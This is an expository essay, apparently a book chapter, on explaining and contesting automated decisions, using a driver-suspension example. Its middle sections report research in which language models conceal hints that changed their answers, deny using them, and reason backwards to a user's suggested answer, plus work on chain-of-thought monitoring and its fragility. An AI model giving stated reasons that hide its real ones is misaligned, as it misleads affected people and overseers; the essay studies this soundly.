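The readable model did as well as the neural network on the defendants and better on the loan applicants, but this is weak evidence. The test covered only 200 loan applicants, so the gap of four percentage points is eight people. According to Slack and colleagues, about 70% of the applicants in the dataset are good customers, so a program that approved everyone would have been right about as often as the neural network. For the defendants, the models had to predict the risk group an existing program had assigned, not whether anyone reoffended. Krishna and colleagues themselves say that complex models are often more accurate.

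The results show that a company with a table of facts about each person should not assume that it needs an opaque program. It can train an opaque program and a readable one on its own data and compare them, which takes few resources. It should also count how many errors people get corrected afterwards. Suppose the opaque program wrongly suspends 90 drivers a year and the readable one 100. If 10 of the 90 prove their case, and 30 of the 100 do because they can see which fact to dispute, the opaque program leaves 80 drivers wrongly suspended and the readable one 70.

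People can misread even a readable model. Someone who sees the term 30D in the driver formula may conclude that a detour flag always adds 30 points, although it adds 70 for a new account. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. These risks are a reason to test a readable model with the people who will use it, but they hardly justify preferring an opaque one, since another reader can correct a misreading of a public formula.

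Post-hoc methods also remain useful to developers. When Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME and found that their program relied on words in message headers, they could check the training data to confirm it. A wrong explanation would have wasted some of their time, whereas a driver who follows one may lose her appeal. Developers still need to avoid methods that ignore the model, because these cannot reveal its faults.

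Rudin's proposal is hardest to apply to images and language. A formula with a separate weight for each of a million pixels could be published, but no single pixel means anything to a reader. Designs like the one in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* show which part of a picture counted, but not what the network detected there. Nobody has a short formula that can interpret a driver's message about a closed road, either. A company could limit the problem by using a language model to extract facts from the message, such as the street and the time, and a readable rule to decide on the suspension. The driver could then check the facts and the rule, but if the language model classified her account as false, the rule would not explain why.

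## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

If a language model classified the driver's message about the closed road as false, the company may be able to read the model's stated reasons. Many models now write a chain of thought before they answer, and an agent can write one before each action. Here the model might write that the mapping service shows the road open and the driver has a motive to lie, so her account is not credible. The driver could follow this explanation without mathematics and dispute the facts in it, and the model wrote it before the suspension. It looks much more like the account a forum asks for than a list of Shapley values does.

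Researchers often treat a model's chain of thought (CoT) as an explanation of its output. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used the technique and estimated that 244 of them also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Of 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did so.

A language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones because of how it produces text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes all the text so far through a fixed series of calculations, called layers, and picks a likely continuation. It writes its reasons the same way, and nothing in the procedure checks them against the calculations behind the verdict. Those calculations may settle the verdict before the model writes any reasoning, in which case the reasoning only justifies it.

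But each token also becomes input for the next one. A model can write down an intermediate result and use it later, like someone doing long division on paper, and then the text is part of the computation. A reader who has only the text can't tell whether the model used it this way.

### The hint experiment

Researchers usually don't know a model's real reason for an answer, so they plant one. The experiment has four steps:

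1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. See whether the answer changes to the hinted one. If it does, the hint presumably caused the change.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate:

Disclosure rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

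Suppose the ride-hailing company's agent reads the driver's file and finds her message credible. The company runs the agent again with one extra line, in which a senior analyst says she is lying, and the agent rejects her account. If the agent's stated reasoning cites only the mapping service, that reasoning is unfaithful, because the mapping data was the same when the agent believed her.

Miles Turpin and co-authors introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern.

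Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so the models were not omitting it for brevity. When further training increased the use of hints, the reasoning still mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also reports cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hint in the question while evidently using one.

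Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results for the five hints that added text to the question. A Claude model judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. A separate procedure searched for keywords such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

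| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
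| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged that the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably disclose it more often. The models disclosed hints that suggested cheating more often than hints that appealed to an expert or to their own consistency. This is unfortunate for trust decisions, because an agent is much more likely to see a colleague's opinion than a stolen answer key.

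The percentages depend heavily on the experiment's design. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's experiment. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible updates to the model. For the professor hint, the two ways of judging the same texts differ by more than 40 percentage points. One likely reason is that a text can mention the professor and then present separate reasoning for the professor's answer, with no statement that the answer depended on the hint. An investigator could follow up such a mention, but the driver could not learn from it that the analyst's opinion decided her case.

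Young also counts every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint, although a model that is guessing may switch when anything in the question changes. The sixth kind of hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If the hint about an earlier answer had the same number of accidental switches, they would account for more than a quarter of its 650 cases, and it would have been correct for the reasoning to omit the hint in those cases. Excluding them would raise that hint's disclosure rate from 36% to about 50%, which is still poor.

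A driver might never see the chain of thought, because the company would probably base its letter on the model's final answer. Young searched both texts for keywords and found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword searches are crude, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A company that keeps only the final answer may be discarding the more faithful text.

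### Whether leaving something out makes an account false

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), object that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, because it counts an omission as unfaithfulness. A paragraph can't record a calculation spread across billions of numbers, so every chain of thought omits something. Lanham and co-authors measured faithfulness another way, by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes to see whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava found that in some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

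This is a good objection to calling such reasoning worthless, since the reasoning may have contributed to the answer even though the hint did too. But the objection is less reassuring to someone who wants to contest a decision. Without the analyst's note, the agent believed the driver, so the note was more than one detail among thousands. If the letter explaining the decision to her cites the map and omits the note, every sentence in it may be true, but she will still spend her appeal arguing about the map instead of the note.

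Zaman and Srivastava also found that the models were much more likely to mention the hint when given a larger computing budget, as measured across several reasoning texts instead of one. That helps a developer who can generate and compare many texts. But the driver received only one text with her suspension, and she can't learn how that decision was made from a disclosure in another run.

Another objection is that planted hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore used ordinary questions without hints and looked for contradictory answers. Suppose that a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. If it supports the two answers with different arguments, it probably leaned towards "yes" and produced an argument to fit. Reasoning models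 did this less than other models, but none was entirely faithful.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies the idea to decisions about people. Models acted as recruiters, loan officers and university admissions officers, and the experiment tested whether particular applicant characteristics changed their decisions. A characteristic counted as an "unverbalized bias" only if its effect was statistically significant and the chain of thought did not cite it. A company could test drivers' messages the same way, for example by rewriting them in broken English and counting how many verdicts change. A pattern across many cases would show that the stated reasons are incomplete, but not which driver would have been believed.

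### When the model needs to write things down

Most of the hints in these experiments are very easy to use. A model that reads "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is A" doesn't need to write out any reasoning to use the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested harder hints.

METR gave three models mathematical problems along with clues to the answers. The models had failed these problems in all ten earlier attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The model had to work out the original length, 11 inches, and add 4 to get the problem's answer, 15. METR estimated how well a model could solve each clue without writing anything, and concentrated on the clues the model could hardly ever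 solve that way.

In 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's test is more lenient than Anthropic's. If a model wrote that it had multiplied 8 by 2 because of a dream, and then added 7 as the clue required, METR would count the reasoning as faithful because it shows the steps, even though it misstates where they came from. By the stricter test of whether the model mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

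METR then gave another model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had worked out the answer mathematically. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well when the clue was easy and the reasoning never mentioned it. METR concludes that a chain of thought can be unfaithful and still reveal what a monitor needs to know. It suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that the model uses for difficult work, not a narrative of everything that influenced it.

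The detector's task was easier than it would be in the driver's case. If a model gives the right answer to a very hard problem without a valid derivation, something is obviously missing. A verdict on the driver's message needs no derivation. A few plausible sentences can support either conclusion, so nothing looks missing if the model leaves out one of the influences. If a company checked 10,000 decisions, 100 of them affected by a hidden influence, then even at METR's error rates it would catch 99 of the 100 but also wrongly flag about 376 of the others.

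METR's result applies better to long tasks than to quick judgements. An agent that breaks into a server has to find a weakness, try it and adapt when it fails, and it will probably write much of this down. But a model can decide whether to believe a single message without writing anything. Investigators will therefore probably learn more from the reasoning text about elaborate misconduct than about the small trust decisions that agents make constantly.

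A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and co-authors call the readability of models' reasoning a "fragile" opportunity. Gizmodo notes that the co-authors included several OpenAI researchers. One danger they describe is training that rewards a model for how its reasoning looks. If a developer penalised every chain of thought that mentioned a driver's nationality, the model could learn to stop mentioning nationality while still using it. Another is a design that has the model reason more internally and write less down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear such designs will spread until people can't follow models' reasoning steps at all. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

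### Looking at the calculation itself

In the hint experiment, researchers infer a model's reasons from its behaviour. Sometimes researchers can trace the calculation instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built a more readable copy of parts of it, made of "features" that each respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They traced which features activated which others, then suppressed some of them in the original model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the copy.

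Researchers examined how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two paths running in parallel. One uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum is somewhere near 92. The other looks only at the last digits and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found that Claude had used the same two paths to get its answer in this conversation.

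Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. Its method of adding developed separately, as training adjusted its weights to improve its predictions. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives independent evidence that models don't add as schoolchildren do. It found that three other models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and add them by an operation similar to turning the hands of a clock.

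Claude gave this explanation after a one-word answer, so it is not evidence against a chain of thought. If the model had written out the columns first, it might have used them. But the example resembles the case where the company suspends the driver and then asks the agent why. The agent's reply would be a post-hoc explanation, like those from LIME or SHAP. The same model would produce the decision and the explanation, but it could use quite different calculations for each.

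Lindsey and colleagues also traced reasoning that came before the answer. In one problem, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written reasoning, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5. The trace shows that the model had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 and writing down the result as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match it. When the problem used the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

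An agent could treat an employee's suspicion in the same way. If the employee had noted that the driver was probably lying, the agent might start from that conclusion and look for weaknesses in her story to support it. Each weakness could be real, and a reader would see an orderly argument from evidence to verdict.

This evidence shows that such mismatches happen, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes. The readable copy is also imperfect, and it doesn't show why the model paid attention to the user's suggestion. Nobody could yet rely on this method to check the reasons for each suspension.

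### Whether a model can report its own state

A model might still have some access to its own calculations, which developers could improve. To study this, researchers need a standard for what counts as introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires four things of a model's report about itself:

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: it would have been different if the internal state had been different.
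- Internality: the model did not infer it from its own earlier output, as any reader could.
- Metacognitive representation: the model in some way registers the state before putting it into words, so that the report is more than an impulse to say a certain word.

Claude's account of its addition already fails the first.

In the main experiment, called concept injection, researchers record the model's internal activity when someone asks it about a topic, such as lightning, and subtract its average activity for other topics. This leaves a pattern that represents lightning. They add this pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation and ask whether it detects an injected thought. Since the researchers know what they added, they can mark the reply right or wrong.

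*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept in about 20% of trials and almost never reported one when there was none. It also cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of extra training let models detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and name 71.2% of the concepts, none of which had appeared in that training.

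The injection may simply push the model to talk about lightning. *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this problem by injecting the concept early in the conversation and removing it before asking the question. The visible text is the same with or without the injection, so answers that are right more often than chance must draw on the model's internal state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also changes the internal state while keeping the visible text fixed. *Latent Introspection* interprets such results as a simple process in which the injected pattern persists and later calculations use it, whereas *A mechanistic study* finds that the model processes information about its state and regulates whether to report it. The latter paper calls this metacognitive in a functional sense.

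The driver has little reason to care which is right, because in both cases the model reports that a concept is active, and she wants to know what caused the decision. The concept "lying" could be active, for example, because the agent had considered the possibility and rejected it. To report a cause correctly, the model would have to represent what it would have decided without the analyst's note, and these experiments don't test whether it does.

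Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest why some influences on a model may never appear in its account of itself. They looked for the part of Claude's internal activity that it can put into words. For each word in its vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activity makes the model more likely, on average, to say that word now or later. Only about 25 of these patterns are meaningfully active at any moment, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

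This small part matters for reasoning as well as for speech. To answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model has to identify the animal as a spider without naming it. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the corresponding new answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

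The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal patterns for "Spanish" and "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The calculations that chose the next words bypassed the swapped patterns and still used the real language, even though the model's report of the language was wrong.

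The driver's writing might affect the agent's verdict through this kind of automatic processing. The agent could then find her less credible because of her spelling but give other reasons, and it would have no representation of "spelling" that it could report. No experiment has shown this for credibility judgements. The method also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and the researchers call it an approximate and incomplete picture. But it suggests a specific way a model could omit a cause without hiding anything, so a company can't solve the problem just by instructing its agent to be honest.

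### People also give wrong reasons

Psychologists found something similar in people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was the choice of 40% of the shoppers, and the pair on the far left of only 12%. None gave the position of the stockings as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied it had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by what would plausibly cause it rather than by observing their own thinking. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is similar.

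In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and co-authors got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In 3 of the 15 pairs, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 participants a questionnaire about moral questions and secretly reversed two of the statements they had rated. Of these participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

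Critics have narrowed these conclusions. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) point out that the position of the stockings may have affected choices only indirectly. Shoppers probably looked from left to right and settled on the last pair if it seemed at least as good as the others. If so, a shopper who said she liked the quality was describing a real part of her decision. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report quite accurately what they are thinking about while they do a task, but become less accurate when someone asks them afterwards why they did it. This is similar to the difference between a chain of thought the model needs to reach its answer and an explanation it writes later.

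Questioning can also improve people's reports. Claire Petitmengin and co-authors (2013) repeated the experiment with the photographs, but for some choices an expert interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. Participants detected the exchange in 80% of those cases. Choosing between strangers' faces is also trivial, and an employee who suspends a driver has more reason to remember why.

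Employees' explanations can therefore be as wrong as a model's, and a company that replaced its agent with a manager would not necessarily get truer reasons. This supports Zerilli's warning against overestimating how transparent human decisions are. But it doesn't make the agent's reasons more reliable, and institutions have ways of dealing with unreliable people. A tribunal can question the manager under oath, compare her answers with her emails and what her colleagues remember, and punish her if she lied. Knowing this when she makes the decision gives her a reason to take care and keep notes.

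A tribunal could also question the agent, but each answer would be more generated text, and the agent has nothing to lose by answering wrongly. If asked whether the analyst's note influenced it, the agent may give a sincere-sounding denial, as the shoppers did. The company can learn more by deleting the note and running the agent on the same file twenty times. If the agent accepts the driver's account in most of those runs but rejects it in most runs that include the note, the note influenced the decision, whatever reason the chain of thought gave.

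## What affected people and human overseers can do with an explanation

Suppose the ride-hailing company gives only faithful explanations. The driver with all three marks and the employee who reviews suspensions both learn that the program suspended the driver because of a detour flag on a new account. The driver wants the decision reversed, and the employee is supposed to notice when the program is wrong. Even with this explanation, both still have to find out whether the decision was right.

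### Two standards for a correct decision

To show that a decision was wrong, a person needs a standard of correctness. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define two, and both start from the decision-maker's own aims. The ride-hailing company wants to suspend cheats and nobody else. A decision is normatively correct if it matches the truth about the person, so the company should suspend a driver if she cheats and leave her alone if she doesn't. The company can't observe this directly, so it relies on data and a threshold. A decision is epistemically correct if it applies the threshold to the true probability, given the person's true data. For the driver model, the definitions are:

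- Normatively correct: suspend if y = 1
- Epistemically correct: suspend if p(x) ≥ τ
- Actual decision: suspend if p̂(x̃) ≥ τ

Here y is 1 if the driver cheats, x is her true data, p(x) is the real proportion of cheats among drivers with those data, and τ is the threshold. The actual decision uses the program's estimate p̂ and the recorded data x̃, and either may be wrong.

If 80% of drivers with a detour flag and a new account are cheats, and the threshold for suspension is a 60% chance of cheating, suspending all of them is epistemically correct but still normatively wrong for the 20% who are honest.

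These standards help the driver because she only has to show that the company failed by its own criteria, not win an argument about ethics. But she can't use them to challenge the company's choice of threshold. If the company set the threshold at 20 by ignoring most of her loss, a suspension that correctly applies it is still epistemically correct. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people may also object to a threshold on ethical grounds, but they leave such objections aside.

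### Why a strange explanation doesn't overturn a decision

Explanations seem most useful for challenging a decision when they reveal something absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a program on data about 1,000 German loan applicants. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved her for 1,382. An explanation generated with LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved her chances. Something is clearly wrong with this program, but the mistake may be that it would have approved the larger loan, in which case the refusal could still be right.

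Freiesleben and colleagues generalise this with three common intuitions. People expect nearly identical applicants to get the same decision, and a counterfactual can show that they don't. People expect a higher income to help or a larger loan to hurt, and LIME can show the opposite effect. People also regard certain facts as sufficient reason for a decision, but an Anchors rule may show that the program treats other facts as sufficient for the opposite decision. They prove that, under certain conditions, a conflict with a correct intuition means there is an error somewhere near the person's case, though not necessarily in her own decision.

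For example, suppose an applicant's true chance of repaying a loan is a number x between 0 and 1, and the bank should approve anyone whose chance is above 0.5. Its faulty program estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

| x, the true chance | Program's estimate | Program's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | approve | refuse |
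| 0.60 | 0.80 | approve | approve |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | approve | approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that she would have got the loan at 0.26. The bank's mistake is to approve the applicant at 0.26, but the two cases are so similar that refusing the first looks unfair. For the applicant at 0.60, LIME shows that a higher x lowers her estimated chance. This faithfully describes a bad program, but the program decides her case and all those close to it correctly.

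The argument is less convincing for Anchors. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an applicant at 0.55 and a reason for refusal that applies only below 0.5. If the reason had applied to her and been sufficient, the conflict would have shown that the decision about her was wrong. In practice, though, few facts are sufficient by themselves. A very high salary may seem enough to justify a loan, but large debts can outweigh it.

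Explanations help the driver even less if she took the detour because the road was closed. An attribution depends only on the program, its inputs and a comparison group, and the program receives the same flag whether the road was open or closed. Her Shapley values, LIME coefficients and counterfactuals are therefore identical in both cases, and no one can learn from them that the flag was a mistake.

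### Three kinds of evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving more weight to three kinds of evidence: equally good models that disagree, incorrect data, and relevant facts the program never considered.

Developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which is known as predictive multiplicity. The models may differ only in the random numbers with which training began. Suppose the company trains 100 such versions of its program, of which 70 suspend the driver and 30 do not. If suspension is epistemically correct, 30 versions are wrong about her, and if it is incorrect, 70 are wrong. A version picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general,

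chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that suspend, share that do not)

A 30% chance of error is a good reason to review her case, but hardly enough to reinstate her without a review. If the versions split evenly, her suspension in effect depended on which version the company happened to use. The company must draw the versions at random and without reference to her file, since otherwise it could pick ones that agree. Even if all 100 agree, they could still be wrong. If they all learned from flags that ignore road closures, they would probably all make the same mistake.

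Incorrect data are easier to argue about. If the driver proves that the flag should not be on her file, the company can run the program again without it, and her score falls from 90 to 20. To refuse her after that, the company would have to deny that its own program gives the right answer from the right data. To make this argument, she needs to see her data and find out what the program would decide once they are corrected.

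The third kind is evidence about something the program doesn't measure. If a program accuses a student of cheating, she might produce early drafts and a version history of her essay. The accusation may have been reasonable given the program's data, but it may no longer be reasonable given the drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that more evidence, if used in the best possible way, never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

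The proof works for a threshold of 50%, but the result can fail at others. Suppose 200 drivers each have a 65% chance of being cheats. At a threshold of 60%, the company suspends them all, including 70 honest ones. New evidence then divides them into 100 drivers with a 75% chance and 100 with a 55% chance. The company now suspends only the first 100, 25 of whom are honest, and leaves 55 cheats at work. Mistakes rise from 70 to 80, but at €600 for each wrongful suspension and €400 for each missed cheat, the cost falls from €42,000 to €37,000. So the case for considering extra evidence holds at any threshold, provided that the threshold is based on the right costs and people count costs rather than mistakes.

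A closed road could be a case of incorrect data or of missing evidence, depending on how D is defined. In the model, D = 1 means that the monitoring software has flagged a detour. It has, so the record is accurate and the closure is new evidence. If D = 1 meant "she took a needless detour", it would be false and the company would only have to correct it. The program can process a corrected flag but has no input for a road closure, so someone has to judge how far the closure reduces the chance that she is a cheat, and she has to persuade them. A company can make its records very hard to dispute by defining them as the outputs of its own software, so a right to correct data isn't much use to her without a right to submit new evidence.

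Supplying all this would cost the company money, because it would have to train extra models, answer queries and read what drivers send in. Freiesleben and colleagues respond that a right to contest decisions means little without such evidence, and that a company unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. They assume that the decision-maker wants to get each case right, and leave open who should supply the evidence and mediate when the decision-maker doesn't want to.

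### Letting people choose the questions

Like Bordt and colleagues, Huang and Grote (2026) treat the two sides as adversaries in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Huang and Grote also require less of an explanation. Information meets their overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision, and their lower triggering standard if it only reveals a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review. The applicant who would have got a larger loan has a good case under the triggering standard. The proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues show only that she hasn't yet met the overturn standard.

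Huang and Grote find counterfactuals most promising for exposing discrimination. Showing that a rejected applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, may be enough to challenge the decision. Other cases require more knowledge. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, did badly on personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skilled jobs. He could have learned from a counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have needed to show that his illness explained the result and did not affect his work.

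A single counterfactual may also miss discrimination. A non-white woman who was refused an interview might still have been refused one as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but offered one as a white man. With ten protected characteristics recorded as yes or no, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

A counterfactual can also show that a pattern doesn't apply to a person. In an invented example, a hospital's program predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and his danger is too much iron. If he knows enough medicine to see the problem, he can argue that the prediction is wrong for him even if it is right for most vegans.

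Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find incorrect data. A bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because of a mistake in her recorded debts might tell her that she would have got it with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure. She could then calculate that hers is already lower. But the bank might instead tell her that she would have got it with more savings, and she would never discover the mistake. The bank could more simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

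Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the program several questions of their own. The driver could ask about the low rating and then about the flag, and learn which is worth disputing. Helping her decide what to dispute is the most useful thing an explanation can do, although it can't prove her case.

Running the program again with a changed input is also more reliable than working out the new result by hand. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people models that researchers usually regard as readable and asked them how a small change in the input would affect the output. Participants made more mistakes when the calculation required more steps. A published formula therefore helps some drivers less than a web page where they can change one fact and see the result.

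The company will object that people could use the answers to reconstruct its program. In the driver model, seven questions would reveal every decision it can make. Huang and Grote accept that the number of questions must be limited, although this makes people less likely to find what they need. They suggest that trained case workers could help people choose their questions. A case worker who had seen five complaints about the same closed street would know what to ask next. Case workers also cost money. People who understand the program could game it, and Huang and Grote expect this to benefit those already well off.

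None of this helps people who never complain. Outside social media, companies seldom publish how often people challenge automated decisions and win, but American health insurance offers a rough comparison. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that in 2023 Medicare Advantage plans, which are private and mainly serve older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of these refusals, but insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones they appealed.

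Software did not make all these decisions. People probably appeal when they expect to win, so 82% may overstate the share of all refusals that were wrong. But even if only one in ten unappealed refusals was wrong, more than 280,000 mistakes went uncorrected.

### Whether explanations help reviewers catch mistakes

An employee who reviews every suspension could catch errors that drivers never report. Baum and co-authors argue for giving reviewers the program's reasons, on the assumption that the reasons help them catch errors. Researchers have tested this assumption repeatedly, with mostly disappointing results.

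In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment. People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better.

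The last apartment in the first experiment tested whether people would correct a bad price. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, its price was far too high. People who could see the model's formula corrected the price less than people who could not, and the same happened in a second experiment with lower prices. The formula showed where the mistake came from, but it also gave people more to read, and the researchers suspect that this made them overlook the odd combination of rooms.

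*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) questioned earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help. In one, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that gave explanations. But the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people could have done better by always agreeing with it, and an explanation could have seemed to help merely by encouraging agreement.

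They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 participants. In one task, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Alone, they were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed how confident it was, and 88% when it also highlighted the words that had influenced it most. Explanations made no significant difference in the other two tasks either, which used book reviews and law school admission questions. Even explanations written by a human expert did not help.

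On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. But on the book reviews, when the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 5% higher with explanations than with the AI's confidence alone. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, which may have taught them to trust the AI less. The AI was wrong about only eight reviews in each review task, so a few unusual texts could have influenced these results.

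Professionals have similar difficulties. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians in 13 American states short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for diagnoses. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard AI with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased AI without explanations lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations, the biased AI still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

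The explanations in this trial revealed the fault. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians knew enough to see that bone density was irrelevant to the diagnosis, but most of the harm remained. A faithful explanation is therefore not enough to prevent harm, even when the reader is an expert.

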